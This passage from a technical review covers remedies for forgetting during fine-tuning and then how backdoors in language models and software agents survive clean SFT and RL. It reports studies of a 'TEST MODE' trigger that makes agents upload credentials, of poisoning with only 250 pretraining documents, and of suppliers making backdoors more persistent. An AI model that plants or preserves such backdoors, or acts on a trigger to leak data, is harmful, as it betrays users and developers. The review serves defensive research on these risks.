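Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of fine-tuning tokens and p is the share of old data in the mixture. The other symbols are constants that depend on the kind of text. Adding old data has the same effect on forgetting as making the model larger, since it multiplies N by 1 + Bp. B is 544 for scientific papers, so a mixture with 1% old data has the same effect as making the model 6.4 times larger. The equivalent figure is 92 times for a set of mathematics problems very unlike the pretraining corpus, and a little under four times for Wikipedia.

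For a model with 109 million weights and three million tokens of scientific papers, the formula gives a rise of 0.21 without old data and 0.10 with 1% old data. The constant E accounts for 0.06 of each figure, and adding more old data cannot reduce it. "Prevent" is therefore too strong a word for a model this small, but adding 1% old data is still worthwhile because it roughly halves the rise.

These results fit with the Verilog test because Bethune and colleagues replayed the corpus each model had actually learned from, so next-token training on it taught the model nothing new.

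Replay also removes much of the need for a low learning rate. Marek and colleagues found that a model with replay could use a high learning rate without the usual forgetting, so it reached its target loss much sooner. Their replay batches were normally a quarter the size of the batches of new data, which adds about 25% to the text processed. The KL penalty adds more computation because it needs predictions from the frozen copy. Most of their models had under 50 million weights, so there is less evidence for large models. Replay also cannot add capacity to a model that has none to spare.

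### Adjusting the learning rate to the loss

According to the bound that Prashant and colleagues derived, the possible damage from one step is roughly proportional to η√L, the learning rate times the square root of the loss on the new examples. Their method, FINCH, keeps that product constant by setting the learning rate to

η = η_base / √L

The rate at a loss of 4 is half the rate at a loss of 1, so training starts slowly and speeds up as the model learns the new material. In practice L is a running average, and a cap stops the rate from growing too large when the loss is small. FINCH needs no old data and adds almost no computation, although the developer still has to search for a good η_base.

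The table compares FINCH with other remedies on learning facts about invented authors. Accuracy is a percentage, and the change is the average change over four general tests, in points.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: accuracy on new facts | Qwen3-4B: general change | Llama-3-8B: accuracy on new facts | Llama-3-8B: general change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.5 | 0.0 | 52.8 | 0.0 |
| Standard SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
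| SFT, small learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| SFT, penalty on weight changes | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 82.5 | −15.7 | 80.8 | −20.2 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

Prashant and colleagues also trained both models on chemistry questions and on instructions in Galician. Across all six combinations of model and task, the average changes add up to a loss of 61.9 points with standard SFT and 3.9 with FINCH. Within each average, gains on some tests offset losses on others. In the Llama model above, a 2.2-point gain on one test partly offsets a 4.2-point drop on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. Learning the new facts also made Qwen3-4B worse at judging how confident to be in its answers, which the four tests don't measure. FINCH reduced this damage by more than a third but did not eliminate it.

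The small learning rate looks poor partly because Prashant and colleagues chose the highest rate that kept average forgetting below two points, which left little room to learn. The theory behind FINCH assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients. A high loss therefore does not lengthen the step in the way the theory's bound assumes. The schedule may work mainly because it keeps the learning rate low early on, when the model fits the new data worst.

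### Does LoRA protect old abilities?

LoRA can only make low-rank changes to the weights, which ought to limit the damage to general ability. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) compared it with full-weight fine-tuning by training Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. After 20 billion tokens of Python, full-weight fine-tuning scored 26.3% on a programming test and averaged 54.5% on three general tests. LoRA with a rank of 256 scored 22.4% on the programming test and averaged 61.7% on the general ones.

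That leaves open whether LoRA forgot less only because it learned less. But when trained on instruction examples about code, LoRA at rank 256 matched the best programming score of full-weight fine-tuning, just under 50%, and still forgot less. At the more usual rank of 16, it reached only 35.8% after four passes through the data. In mathematics, LoRA had little advantage. After 16 passes through the instruction examples, the average scores for general ability were 56.7% for LoRA and 55.9% for full-weight fine-tuning, which had also learned the mathematics in fewer passes. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA tends to offer the better trade-off between learning and forgetting for code, and full-weight fine-tuning for mathematics.

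Marek and colleagues found instead that LoRA learned less mathematics and forgot more than full-weight fine-tuning in their 205-million-weight model. The two studies differ in several ways, and the learning rate is probably the most important. Marek and colleagues gave every method the same very low rate, 0.00001, to minimise forgetting. A rate this low limits the damage from full-weight fine-tuning, but LoRA usually needs a much higher rate to learn well. Biderman and colleagues chose rates by how well the model learned the new task, and full-weight fine-tuning does more damage at such rates. Their model was also more than thirty times larger, and they measured forgetting with multiple-choice tests, while Marek and colleagues measured the loss on pretraining text. Neither study changed these conditions one at a time.

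*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) confirms that the learning rate can reverse the ranking. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both had fitted the new task equally well, but it forgot more at high learning rates. At those rates, LoRA had added many strong directions nearly unrelated to the original ones to the weight matrices. High learning rates cannot explain Marek and colleagues' result, because their test used a low one, but the finding is another reason not to treat LoRA as safe by default.

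A developer can also add a penalty to LoRA. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes one that uses a sample of general data to estimate which changes would raise the old loss most, then penalises those changes more heavily. This is a practical use of the curvature H from the drift formula. The penalty preserved roughly four percentage points more of the old performance than plain LoRA. A stronger penalty preserved more, but the model learned the new task less well or more slowly.

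### Repairing the weights after training

Developers often want to fix a model that somebody else has already fine-tuned. If they have both sets of weights, the easiest repair is to average them:

W = (1 − α) W_old + α W_new

With α at 0.5, every weight is halfway between its old and new values. The results vary widely. In the table above, the averaged models had lost more general ability than the models trained with standard SFT. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so a model halfway between two others can be worse than either. The comparison may also be unfair, because Prashant and colleagues tuned each method for its score on the new task, which could have led them to average in a more aggressively trained model.

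Pruning keeps some of the changes in full and undoes the rest. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, found that they could undo the smallest 90% of changes with little effect on the new task, but the model still forgot badly. They argue that a change does more harm when it is large compared with the original weight, and therefore score each change as

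score = |ΔW| − m × |ΔW| / |W_old|

where ΔW is the change and m is the average size of the original weights in that matrix. Suppose m is 0.02 and two weights have both changed by 0.001. If the original weight was 0.04, the score is 0.0005, but if it was 0.01, the score is −0.001. Pruning would undo the second change first.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its average score on four general tests fell from 62.0% to 14.0%. Pruning brought the score back to 62.4% with no loss on the new task, while averaging the weights raised it only to 43.3%. On a question-answering task, weight averaging recovered almost nothing.

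*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) presents DG-Hard, a repair that works on whole matrices instead of single weights. It starts from the change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. In a matrix of pure random noise, the singular values cluster below a limit that depends on the matrix's shape and the amount of noise. Abro and Tahir argue that the few patterns well above this cluster carry the new task, and that the rest are mostly training noise that damages other abilities. DG-Hard removes the patterns below a cut-off, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median singular value, and adds what is left of the change to the original weights. The repair needs no data and takes minutes on one graphics processor for models of the size they tested.

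They fine-tuned two models, with about three and four billion weights, on seven tasks separately and ran nine general tests on each fine-tuned model. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell and 55 rose by at least three points. After training on medical questions, Qwen3.5-4B dropped from 93.0% to 1.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the average percentage of the damage that each method repaired, and the average percentages that it kept of the unplanned gains and of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the new task.

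| Method | Damage recovered | Unplanned gains kept | New-task accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 80.9 | 73.1 | 97.3 |
| Averaging | 76.3 | 55.8 | 97.5 |
| Pruning, as in Huang and colleagues | 86.9 | −6.2 | 77.8 |
| LoRA in place of full-weight fine-tuning | 85.8 | 4.7 | 94.9 |

DG-Hard's advantage over averaging is mainly that it keeps more of the gains. Averaging recovered slightly more of the drop in the worst collapse (92.3%, against 87.6% for DG-Hard), and it was the better choice on four of the seven tasks for the Llama model. Pruning kept only 77.8% of the new-task accuracy here, whereas Huang and colleagues report 99.67%. The two studies shared four tasks but used different models, so a developer would need to test a repair on their own model before relying on it.

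HyperRepair, from Tang and colleagues, corrects a fine-tuned model with a small side network. A gate adjusts the strength of the correction for each prompt, ideally to near zero for prompts in the model's specialist field. To repair a new model, HyperRepair runs 150 general prompts through it, records how its internal states differ from the original model's, and generates a side network from those differences. Preparing the system takes a lot of compute because it is trained on side networks that must first be trained separately for other fine-tuned models.

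The repaired models kept 99.5% of their specialist performance. Their general average was 93.4% of the original, but they were weaker on tasks that require writing an answer. A Llama model fine-tuned to classify legal clauses fell from 47.6% to zero on MBPP, a programming test, and HyperRepair raised its score only to 17.6%. However, some multiple-choice scores ended up above the original model's.

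### Using both models at once

SFT-as-context uses the fine-tuned model without repairing it. The method comes from the other paper by Tang and colleagues, in which nutrition models estimated the carbohydrates in "Hello, world!". The fine-tuned model answers the query first. The original model then receives the query and that answer, is told to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply.

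When the original model wrote the reply, general scores fell by an average of about 2.2 points instead of 33.2, and most of the specialist skill remained. In coding, the combination scored 53.4% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 55.5% for the fine-tuned models alone. It scored 74.8% on IFEval, almost the same as the original models. In nutrition, it recognised 98.0% of the messages unrelated to food.

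A second attempt at the question does not explain the combination's better results. When the original nutrition models revised their own answers, their estimates hardly improved, and when the fine-tuned models revised theirs, they still treated most unrelated messages as food. The combination also solved queries that neither model could solve alone. For example, when a meal was described in a language other than English, the fine-tuned model could estimate the nutrients but could no longer reply in that language.

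The developer has to keep two models available, and on every query the second can't start until the first finishes. If the specialist writes long chains of reasoning, the second model also has to process a long input. But the method doesn't require access to the second model's weights, so that model can be a commercial one. Giving Gemini 3.5 Flash the answers from a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B cut its average error on nutrition estimates from 17.44 to 14.08.

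### If the original model has a backdoor

The experiments above did not involve backdoored models, so what follows is inferred from how the methods work. All of them aim to preserve the original model's behaviour. That includes any backdoor, which the methods do not distinguish from knowledge of chemistry or French.

Replay could reinforce a backdoor. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the corpus. If a model trained on such a corpus reproduced poisoned documents at the same rate, 100,000 self-generated documents would include about 100 with the trigger, and the KL penalty would train the model to continue them as before. Replaying the original corpus carries the same risk. Replay text without the trigger would not reinforce the backdoor directly, but it might still help the backdoor survive by keeping the model close to its original state. Lower learning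 rates and FINCH could have a similar effect because they reduce the drift that might otherwise gradually remove the backdoor.

Repairs that move the weights back towards their original values could restore a backdoor that fine-tuning had weakened. Averaging weights can also weaken a backdoor, but the developer needs weights from a model without it.

The closest evidence comes from Abro and Tahir's tests of safety behaviour. Fine-tuning on a common-sense task had lowered a Llama model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 88.0% to 75.5%, and DG-Hard raised it to 84.0% without using any safety data. But DG-Hard also reversed a desirable change in a Qwen model: medical training had raised its refusal rate from 95.0% to 99.5%, and DG-Hard lowered it to 91.5%.

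SFT-as-context would expose the user most directly to a backdoor in the original model. Even if fine-tuning had erased the backdoor from the specialist, the original model would still receive the user's query, including any trigger, and write the final reply.

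## Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

A developer who doesn't know about a model's backdoor normally fine-tunes it on clean data, which contains neither the trigger nor the backdoor behaviour, so nothing in the loss corrects the model's response to the trigger. That response can change only as a side effect of training on ordinary inputs, which the model processes with the same weights.

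A toy model shows what would happen without that sharing. Suppose it computes a score, a·x + b·t, where x is the ordinary input and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The gradient for b is proportional to t, so it is zero for every clean example. Clean training could therefore improve a but would never change b, the weight that holds the backdoor.

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex. A strongly convex loss curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, and has a single lowest point. Training reaches that point whether or not the model started with a backdoor. The toy model doesn't meet this condition, because its clean loss is flat in the direction of b. Large networks don't meet it either, because many settings of their weights, including some with a backdoor, fit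 the clean data about equally well. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on all the available clean data often left a model stuck in a region where the backdoor still worked.

### The effect of one clean update

In a language model, triggered and clean inputs do share weights, and Zhan and colleagues use the first-order term of the loss expansion to estimate what that sharing does. Let L_bd be the backdoor loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the malicious response when it sees the trigger. A working backdoor has a low backdoor loss. One step of clean training changes the weights by −ηG_clean, where η is the learning rate and G_clean is the gradient of the loss on clean examples. If G_bd is the gradient of the backdoor loss, then

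L_bd after the step ≈ L_bd before − η G_bd·G_clean

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and G_bd = (0.3, 0.4). If G_clean is (0.5, 0.1), the dot product is 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19, and the backdoor loss falls by 0.019. The clean step has made the backdoor slightly stronger, even though its data didn't include the trigger. If G_clean is (−0.5, 0.1), the dot product is −0.15 + 0.04 = −0.11, and the backdoor loss rises by 0.011. A hundred steps with that effect would raise the loss by 1.1, cutting the probability of the malicious response to a third of its original value.

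When the product is close to zero, a training step on clean data barely changes the backdoor. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that identifies this near-independence of the two gradients as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks.

### Three software agents

Zhan and colleagues tracked backdoors through clean training in software-repair agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The trigger was a code comment containing "TEST MODE", which made the agent run a command that uploaded a credentials file to the attacker's server. They installed the backdoor with 1,000 updates to all the weights. Then, acting as the developer, they ran 3,000 SFT updates on 5,000 recordings of successful repairs, followed by 150 RL steps on a different set of repair tasks. The attacker's data, the developer's SFT data and the test data came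 from separate tasks.

To measure the attack success rate (ASR), they gave each model 100 partly completed sessions containing the trigger and counted how often its next response was the upload command. The table shows the ASR with the trigger at a random point in the session and at the earliest possible point. It also shows how many of 300 repair tasks each model solved, starting from the model with the backdoor already installed.

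| Model | ASR, random point (%): before / after SFT / after RL | ASR, earliest point (%): after SFT / after RL | Tasks solved: before / after SFT / after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100 / 8 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 20 / 20 |
| 7B | 100 / 20 / 20 | 2 / 2 | 13 / 20 / 27 |
| 30B | 100 / 7 / 8 | 6 / 12 | 20 / 16 / 14 |

SFT accounted for nearly all the weakening of the backdoor, though the attack success rate rose and fell along the way. When the trigger appeared at a random point, RL changed the number of successful attacks by at most one in 100 sessions, too small a difference to be meaningful. No model issued the upload command in the matching clean sessions at any point during RL.

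These figures probably understate how often the backdoor could fire. Zhan and colleagues had the models choose the most probable token every time, so an ASR of 20% means that the model produced the upload command in 20 of 100 sessions under that setting. In the other 80, the command may still have had a probability of 10% or 30%, and an agent that samples its responses would then sometimes issue it.

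More SFT on the same recordings reduced the 7B agent's ASR only slightly, from 20% to 17% after another 3,100 updates and to 16% after 800 more. But when Zhan and colleagues instead continued from the 17% checkpoint with 4,871 recordings that the model had never seen, 3,100 updates brought the ASR down to 2%. Novelty may not fully explain the drop, because the new recordings were of failed repairs and this run was longer than the 800-update run from the same checkpoint. Still, the first-order formula suggests why novelty could matter. Once a model has fitted its training examples, G_clean is small, and clean training has little effect on anything, including the backdoor. Unfamiliar data makes G_clean large again.

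### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues turned each of the formula's two parts into a measurement they could make before clean training began. Strength is −log L_bd, which is higher when the model is more certain of the malicious response. The 7B agent had a strength of 10.9, which means it gave that response a probability of about 99.998%. Gradient compatibility is G_bd·G_clean divided by the length of G_bd. It measures how far the clean gradient points in the direction that helps the backdoor, and it is negative when the clean gradient harms the backdoor.

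They then made many variants of one backdoored model, put each through the same clean SFT at least twice, and compared variants that differed mainly in one of the two measurements. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the ASR after SFT ranged from 23% for the weakest to as much as 95% for the strongest. Among variants with nearly the same strength, the ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step.

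The three original agents also fit this pattern. Their compatibility was −0.079 for the 7B model, −0.121 for the 3B and −0.135 for the 30B, and their backdoors survived SFT in the same order. But this is only three models, and the 7B backdoor was also the strongest.

Stronger backdoors probably survive clean training better because the probability of the malicious response has to drop further before the attack success rate changes. If that probability starts at 99.998% and the model always picks its most likely response, clean training has to lower it to around 50% before the success rate moves. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) saw a threshold of this kind in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They planted several backdoors in the same models and trained each model to ignore one trigger. The other backdoors often kept working close to 100% of the time until the model's internal changes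 were similar to those that removing them directly would have caused, and then failed abruptly. These models also always picked their most likely response, so some of the abruptness may come from the measurement method.

The formula is only a rough guide. It describes one small training step, but the gradients it depends on change over the next 3,000. It also assumes plain gradient descent, as the theory behind FINCH does. The variants differed slightly in both measurements at once. Zhan and colleagues also ran this comparison on an earlier split of their data, in which the attacker's, developer's and test data partly overlapped. Backdoors survived much better on that split, where the ordinary 7B backdoor kept an ASR of 40% after SFT, compared with 20% when the tasks were separate. The comparison is therefore better evidence that strength and compatibility matter than of how much they matter.

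The formula also omits a second-order term that matters for a strong backdoor. When L_bd is almost zero, the model is near a minimum of the backdoor loss, so G_bd and the first-order term are tiny. Most of the damage to the backdoor then comes from the omitted term, which grows with the square of the drift. The backdoor could therefore wear away like any other unused skill, even if the clean gradient slightly reinforced it.

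That may explain an awkward result that Cui, Han and colleagues reported in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026). They planted backdoors in small models that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews. They measured how well the clean and backdoor gradients agreed on a scale from −1 to 1. A backdoor with an agreement of 0.60 kept its ASR of 100%, while the ASR of one with an agreement of 0.20 fell from 100% to 70%. The backdoor with more agreement survived better, as expected, but 0.20 is still positive, so on the first-order account the weaker backdoor should have grown stronger. Cui and colleagues also calculated their gradients with respect to the model's final internal state, not its weights, and agreement between the weight gradients might have a different sign.

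Cui and colleagues also tested whether replay protects a backdoor. They took a 1.5B model with a persistent backdoor and trained it further on mathematics and code. Without replay, the backdoor's attack success rate fell to 67% and the model's accuracy on film reviews fell to 81%. When they mixed in clean film reviews, which did not contain the trigger, the attack success rate was 100% and accuracy was 88%. Replay may protect an ordinary backdoor less, because this one had a gradient that agreed well with that of the film-review task.

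A supplier can deliberately make a backdoor more likely to survive clean training. Zhan and colleagues prepared a 7B agent this way, and its attack success rate was still 74% after clean supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The agent ended up solving as many repair tasks as the one with an ordinary backdoor.

### Why reinforcement learning adds little

RL changes the probabilities of outputs that the model produces during training. In the method Zhan and colleagues used, the model attempts each task four times. Suppose the attempts score 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, for an average of 0.4. Training makes the actions in the first attempt more likely and those in the last two less likely, and leaves the second alone. The model issues the upload command only when the trigger is present. The trigger is absent here, so the command appears in none of the attempts and RL does not penalise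 it.

Even if a trigger appeared, the reward might not discourage the response to it. The reward depended only on whether the agent repaired the software and, if it didn't, on how closely its attempt resembled the correct repair. An agent that uploaded the credentials and then fixed the bug would get the full reward.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that clean training failed to remove a backdoor that made a customer-service agent leak personal data. They trained the agent with RL on 200 tasks without the trigger, rewarding it only for completing them. Over three passes, its task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports a similar result for a 4B coding agent. Installing the backdoor had made the agent worse at ordinary tasks, and twelve steps of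 RL restored its performance while the ASR went from 94.8% to 96.2%.

The missing trigger can't fully explain why the backdoor survives RL, because clean SFT doesn't contain the trigger either, and it removed most of the backdoor in the software agents. SFT could also change the weights more. Zhan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for SFT and at most 0.0000005 for RL, and ran twenty times as many SFT updates. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates roughly limits how far any weight can move, and that limit was at least 2,000 times higher for SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL also tends to stay closer to the original model. No experiment here separates these causes, so RL with larger updates might well erode a backdoor.

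SFT does not always weaken a backdoor as much as it did in the software agents. When Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, the ASR stayed above 90% in customer-service tasks and at 100% in web browsing, where the clean data was the original training set with the poisoned examples removed. They counted an attack as successful if the agent leaked data at any point in a task, while Zhan and colleagues gave the agent only one response in which to do so. This difference makes the surviving backdoors look stronger, but it probably does not explain the whole gap.

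The ASR rose during RL in a few cases. The 30B agent's increase from 6% to 12% could be chance, but the 7B agent's ASR rose from 51% to 70% on the earlier, overlapping data with the trigger at the earliest point. The account above explains why RL would leave a backdoor in place, but it does not predict that RL would raise the ASR.

### Different ways for a backdoor to fade

An attack success rate (ASR) that drops from 100% to 7% could reflect several changes inside the model. Some of the best evidence about the mechanisms that could change comes from Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor in pretraining. A few trigger words make the model continue an English text in another language.

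In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that carry the trigger's effect. These are components that move information from one position in the text to another. Of the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger, between three and six were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language in ordinary text. The backdoor seems to use components that the model already had for writing French.

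The backdoor is partly separate from the model's ordinary handling of language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) finds that the 8B model combines the trigger words in the first 10 to 20% of its layers. The resulting signal then runs in directions at right angles to the direction that represents ordinary French. Simple classifiers trained to identify the language from the model's internal state still label the text as English well into the later layers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) likewise distinguishes internal features that detect the trigger from those that route the signal and those that reflect the language of the output.

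If other backdoors have a similar structure, clean training could gradually weaken one, as the loss formula describes, by disturbing the detector or the route so that less of the signal gets through. The part that writes French, or that issues commands in a software agent, is likely to survive because the model uses it constantly in ordinary work.

Alternatively, the model may learn a new behaviour that spreads to triggered inputs and appears instead of the backdoor behaviour. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a backdoor that disappeared when Llama models learned to talk like pirates and returned when they learned to stop. The models had kept the link between the trigger and the backdoor behaviour, but the pirate talk had masked it.

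A model can also still recognise the trigger but respond to it differently, which is the aim of methods that retrain the model to give a harmless answer when the trigger appears. Because the model still recognises the trigger, it might take little training to link the trigger to harmful behaviour again.

Measuring the attack success rate (ASR) cannot show whether training eroded the backdoor or only covered it with a new habit, and Zhan and colleagues did not examine their agents' internals to find out. The difference matters to a developer because a covered backdoor may return as soon as the model loses the covering habit, while a badly eroded one may need new poisoned data to return.

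### Long tasks and short responses

The 30B agent lost most of its ability to repair software while Zhan and colleagues were installing the backdoor. That training taught the upload command directly, which is why the backdoor seemed to survive training that ruined the repair skill. Clean SFT then did far more harm to the backdoor than to what was left of the repair skill.

Oddly, the skill did not come back, although the agent was certainly learning from its clean examples. Its training loss fell from about 0.22 to below 0.03 and its reward rose during RL, yet it solved fewer of the test tasks at the end. By contrast, the coding agent in *Kerkoporta* recovered its ordinary performance within a few steps and kept its backdoor almost intact. General ability and backdoors can evidently change independently, so a change in one does not reliably predict a change in the other.

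A backdoor may outlast a skill because it takes fewer steps. Suppose a repair takes 50 steps and the agent must get every one right. If it is right 99% of the time at each step, it completes 61% of repairs. If drift from fine-tuning lowers that to 95%, it completes only 8%. A backdoor that needs one decision and a short, fixed command would still work 95% of the time, down from 99%, and most tests would hardly show the change. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the actual drop in completed repairs would be smaller.

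This is conjecture, and the evidence on it is mixed. Bouger and colleagues planted some backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", and others that changed the language, tone or capitalisation of whatever it was writing. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to suppress by training against a different backdoor. Twenty updates on clean text had no effect on any of the backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism, but they did not test this. Cui and colleagues' ordinary backdoors also produced a fixed sentence, a short refusal, but clean training on film reviews nearly eliminated two of the three, reducing one from 87% to 4% and the other from 46% to zero. The third, the only one that started at 100%, fell to 70%.

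## Backdoors planted through poisoned pretraining data

The software agents that Zhan and colleagues studied got their backdoors from training that directly taught the malicious command. An attacker who can only publish text has far less control, and only a few experiments have directly tested whether a backdoor planted through published text survives.

### Four attacks on chatbots

In the first study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with between 604 million and 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of Dolma, a public corpus, with poison making up 0.1% of the text. They then turned each model into a chatbot using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on helpful conversations and safe answers, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same data. They tried four attacks, each on its own set of models.

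| Attack | Intended behaviour | Trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Answers with gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeats its prompt, which may be private | Yes | All but the smallest model leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Jailbreak | Complies with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in harmful answers |
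| Belief manipulation | Favours a chosen product or a chosen falsehood | No | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

Three of the four attacks persisted, but one of them, belief manipulation, is not strictly a backdoor because it affects every user. For the gibberish attack, Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as gibberish if a separate model gave it a perplexity above 100. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability that a model gives to each token, so a typical token in these answers had a probability below 1%. Without the trigger, the poisoned chatbots wrote no more gibberish than clean ones.

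Zhang and colleagues called an attack persistent if the poisoned chatbot's behavior still differed measurably from a clean one's. They have no figures from before post-training for most of the attacks, because the tests require a model that can hold a conversation. We therefore know that the effects survived, but not how much SFT and DPO weakened them.

The missing figures matter most for the jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training overwrote it, whereas in the sleeper agents study safety training failed to remove a backdoor installed by fine-tuning. But the trigger still had some effect. When it followed a harmful request, the model often produced incoherent text, which a clean model did not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have had too little pretraining to learn something as complex as answering a harmful request coherently. If so, the jailbreak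 may never have worked properly, and safety training had less to remove than the result suggests.

Post-training also worked against this attack more directly than against the others. The harmful requests in the poison came from the Anthropic-HH conversations, and the safety training used safe answers from the same collection. It therefore taught the chatbots to refuse the kind of request that the backdoor was meant to make them answer. The clean data included no equally specific training against writing gibberish or copying a prompt.

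### How much poison it takes, and how slowly it fades

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the corpus. If an attack needed a fixed share, it would become harder as corpora grow. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and used the gibberish attack because it works on a base model. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, and the rest on half or double that amount. At every size, 250 poisoned documents raised the perplexity of triggered output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is already noticeable. The attack failed with 100 documents.

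Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the corpus for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model. The backdoor worked about equally well in both models, even though the larger one had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text. Earlier results fit this pattern. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect from gibberish poison at 0.001% of their corpus, or about a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or about 100,000.

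To find out how a backdoor fades, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. They planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Once it worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly, and how quickly depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training. With one mixture, the ASR fell faster at first than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps. They tested only three mixtures and draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last. But all three started near 100%, so the ASR straight after planting was a poor guide to how well the backdoor would persist.

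In a related run, they trained the model on five poisoned batches close to the end of pretraining and then on clean text. Each doubling of the number of clean steps lowered the attack success rate by about the same amount. Just after the poisoning, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too, but this soon became rare. Clean training therefore weakened the backdoor slightly but also made it harder to find by trying similar inputs.

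Souly and colleagues say they did not test realistic post-training, but they ran a small substitute, which they call simulated alignment. They fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers. Its attack success rate dropped almost to zero, whether or not they had first trained the model on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

That is a much faster decline than clean pretraining produced, and it took far less data. However, the examples trained the model to do the opposite of the backdoor behaviour, as safety training had done with the jailbreak. A developer can prepare such examples only by guessing what the backdoor does. A developer might reasonably guess that it is a jailbreak and use safety training against it, but few would think to teach an agent not to run one particular command.

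### A backdoor that appeared after clean training

Hu and colleagues tested such a command through a full sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (RL). Alongside the 4B model, they trained versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights on the same amount of text and poison, and ran each size three times with different random seeds. The table gives the average results for poison that stated the rule in ordinary prose. Each cell gives Pass@32 first, then Pass@1, the percentage of all attempts that contained the malicious command.

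| Trigger | Model | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6B | 8.0 / 0.3 | 14.2 / 0.7 | 15.4 / 0.8 | 13.1 / 0.7 |
| File path | 1.7B | 2.9 / 0.1 | 55.9 / 14.1 | 56.0 / 13.6 | 51.9 / 10.9 |
| File path | 4B | 30.2 / 3.8 | 92.0 / 48.7 | 91.3 / 48.3 | 92.7 / 50.9 |
| Rare characters | 0.6B | 0.4 / 0.0 | 3.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.3 | 2.1 / 0.1 |
| Rare characters | 1.7B | 1.1 / 0.0 | 6.8 / 0.8 | 6.9 / 0.8 | 4.0 / 0.4 |
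| Rare characters | 4B | 0.4 / 0.0 | 13.1 / 2.2 | 13.8 / 2.3 | 10.5 / 1.8 |

Clean SFT made the backdoor more visible in every row. The unfamiliar chat template is probably only part of the reason, because the base models could hardly answer requests with commands and scored about zero on an ordinary command-line test. A model that has learned from its corpus which command goes with a trigger can't act on that rule until it has learned to issue commands, which half of the SFT examples taught.

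The average for the 4B base model combines three very different runs. After pretraining, the backdoor appeared on only 1.3% and about 4% of prompts in two runs, but on 85% in the third. Even in that run, only 11% of individual attempts contained the command, far fewer than after SFT. A base model can evidently sometimes act on the rule without post-training, but nobody has explained why only one of the three runs did.

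DPO changed almost nothing, which is unsurprising because its training data was about the safety of conversational answers. RL lowered Pass@32 slightly in five of the six rows and left the strongest backdoor unchanged. The RL learning rate was 40 times the highest that Zhan and colleagues used for RL, and the training greatly improved the agents' command-line skills. The updates were therefore large enough to change the model's behaviour, although a KL penalty limited how much the model could change. The evidence that RL on clean tasks can leave a backdoor intact is thus better here than it was for the earlier agents.

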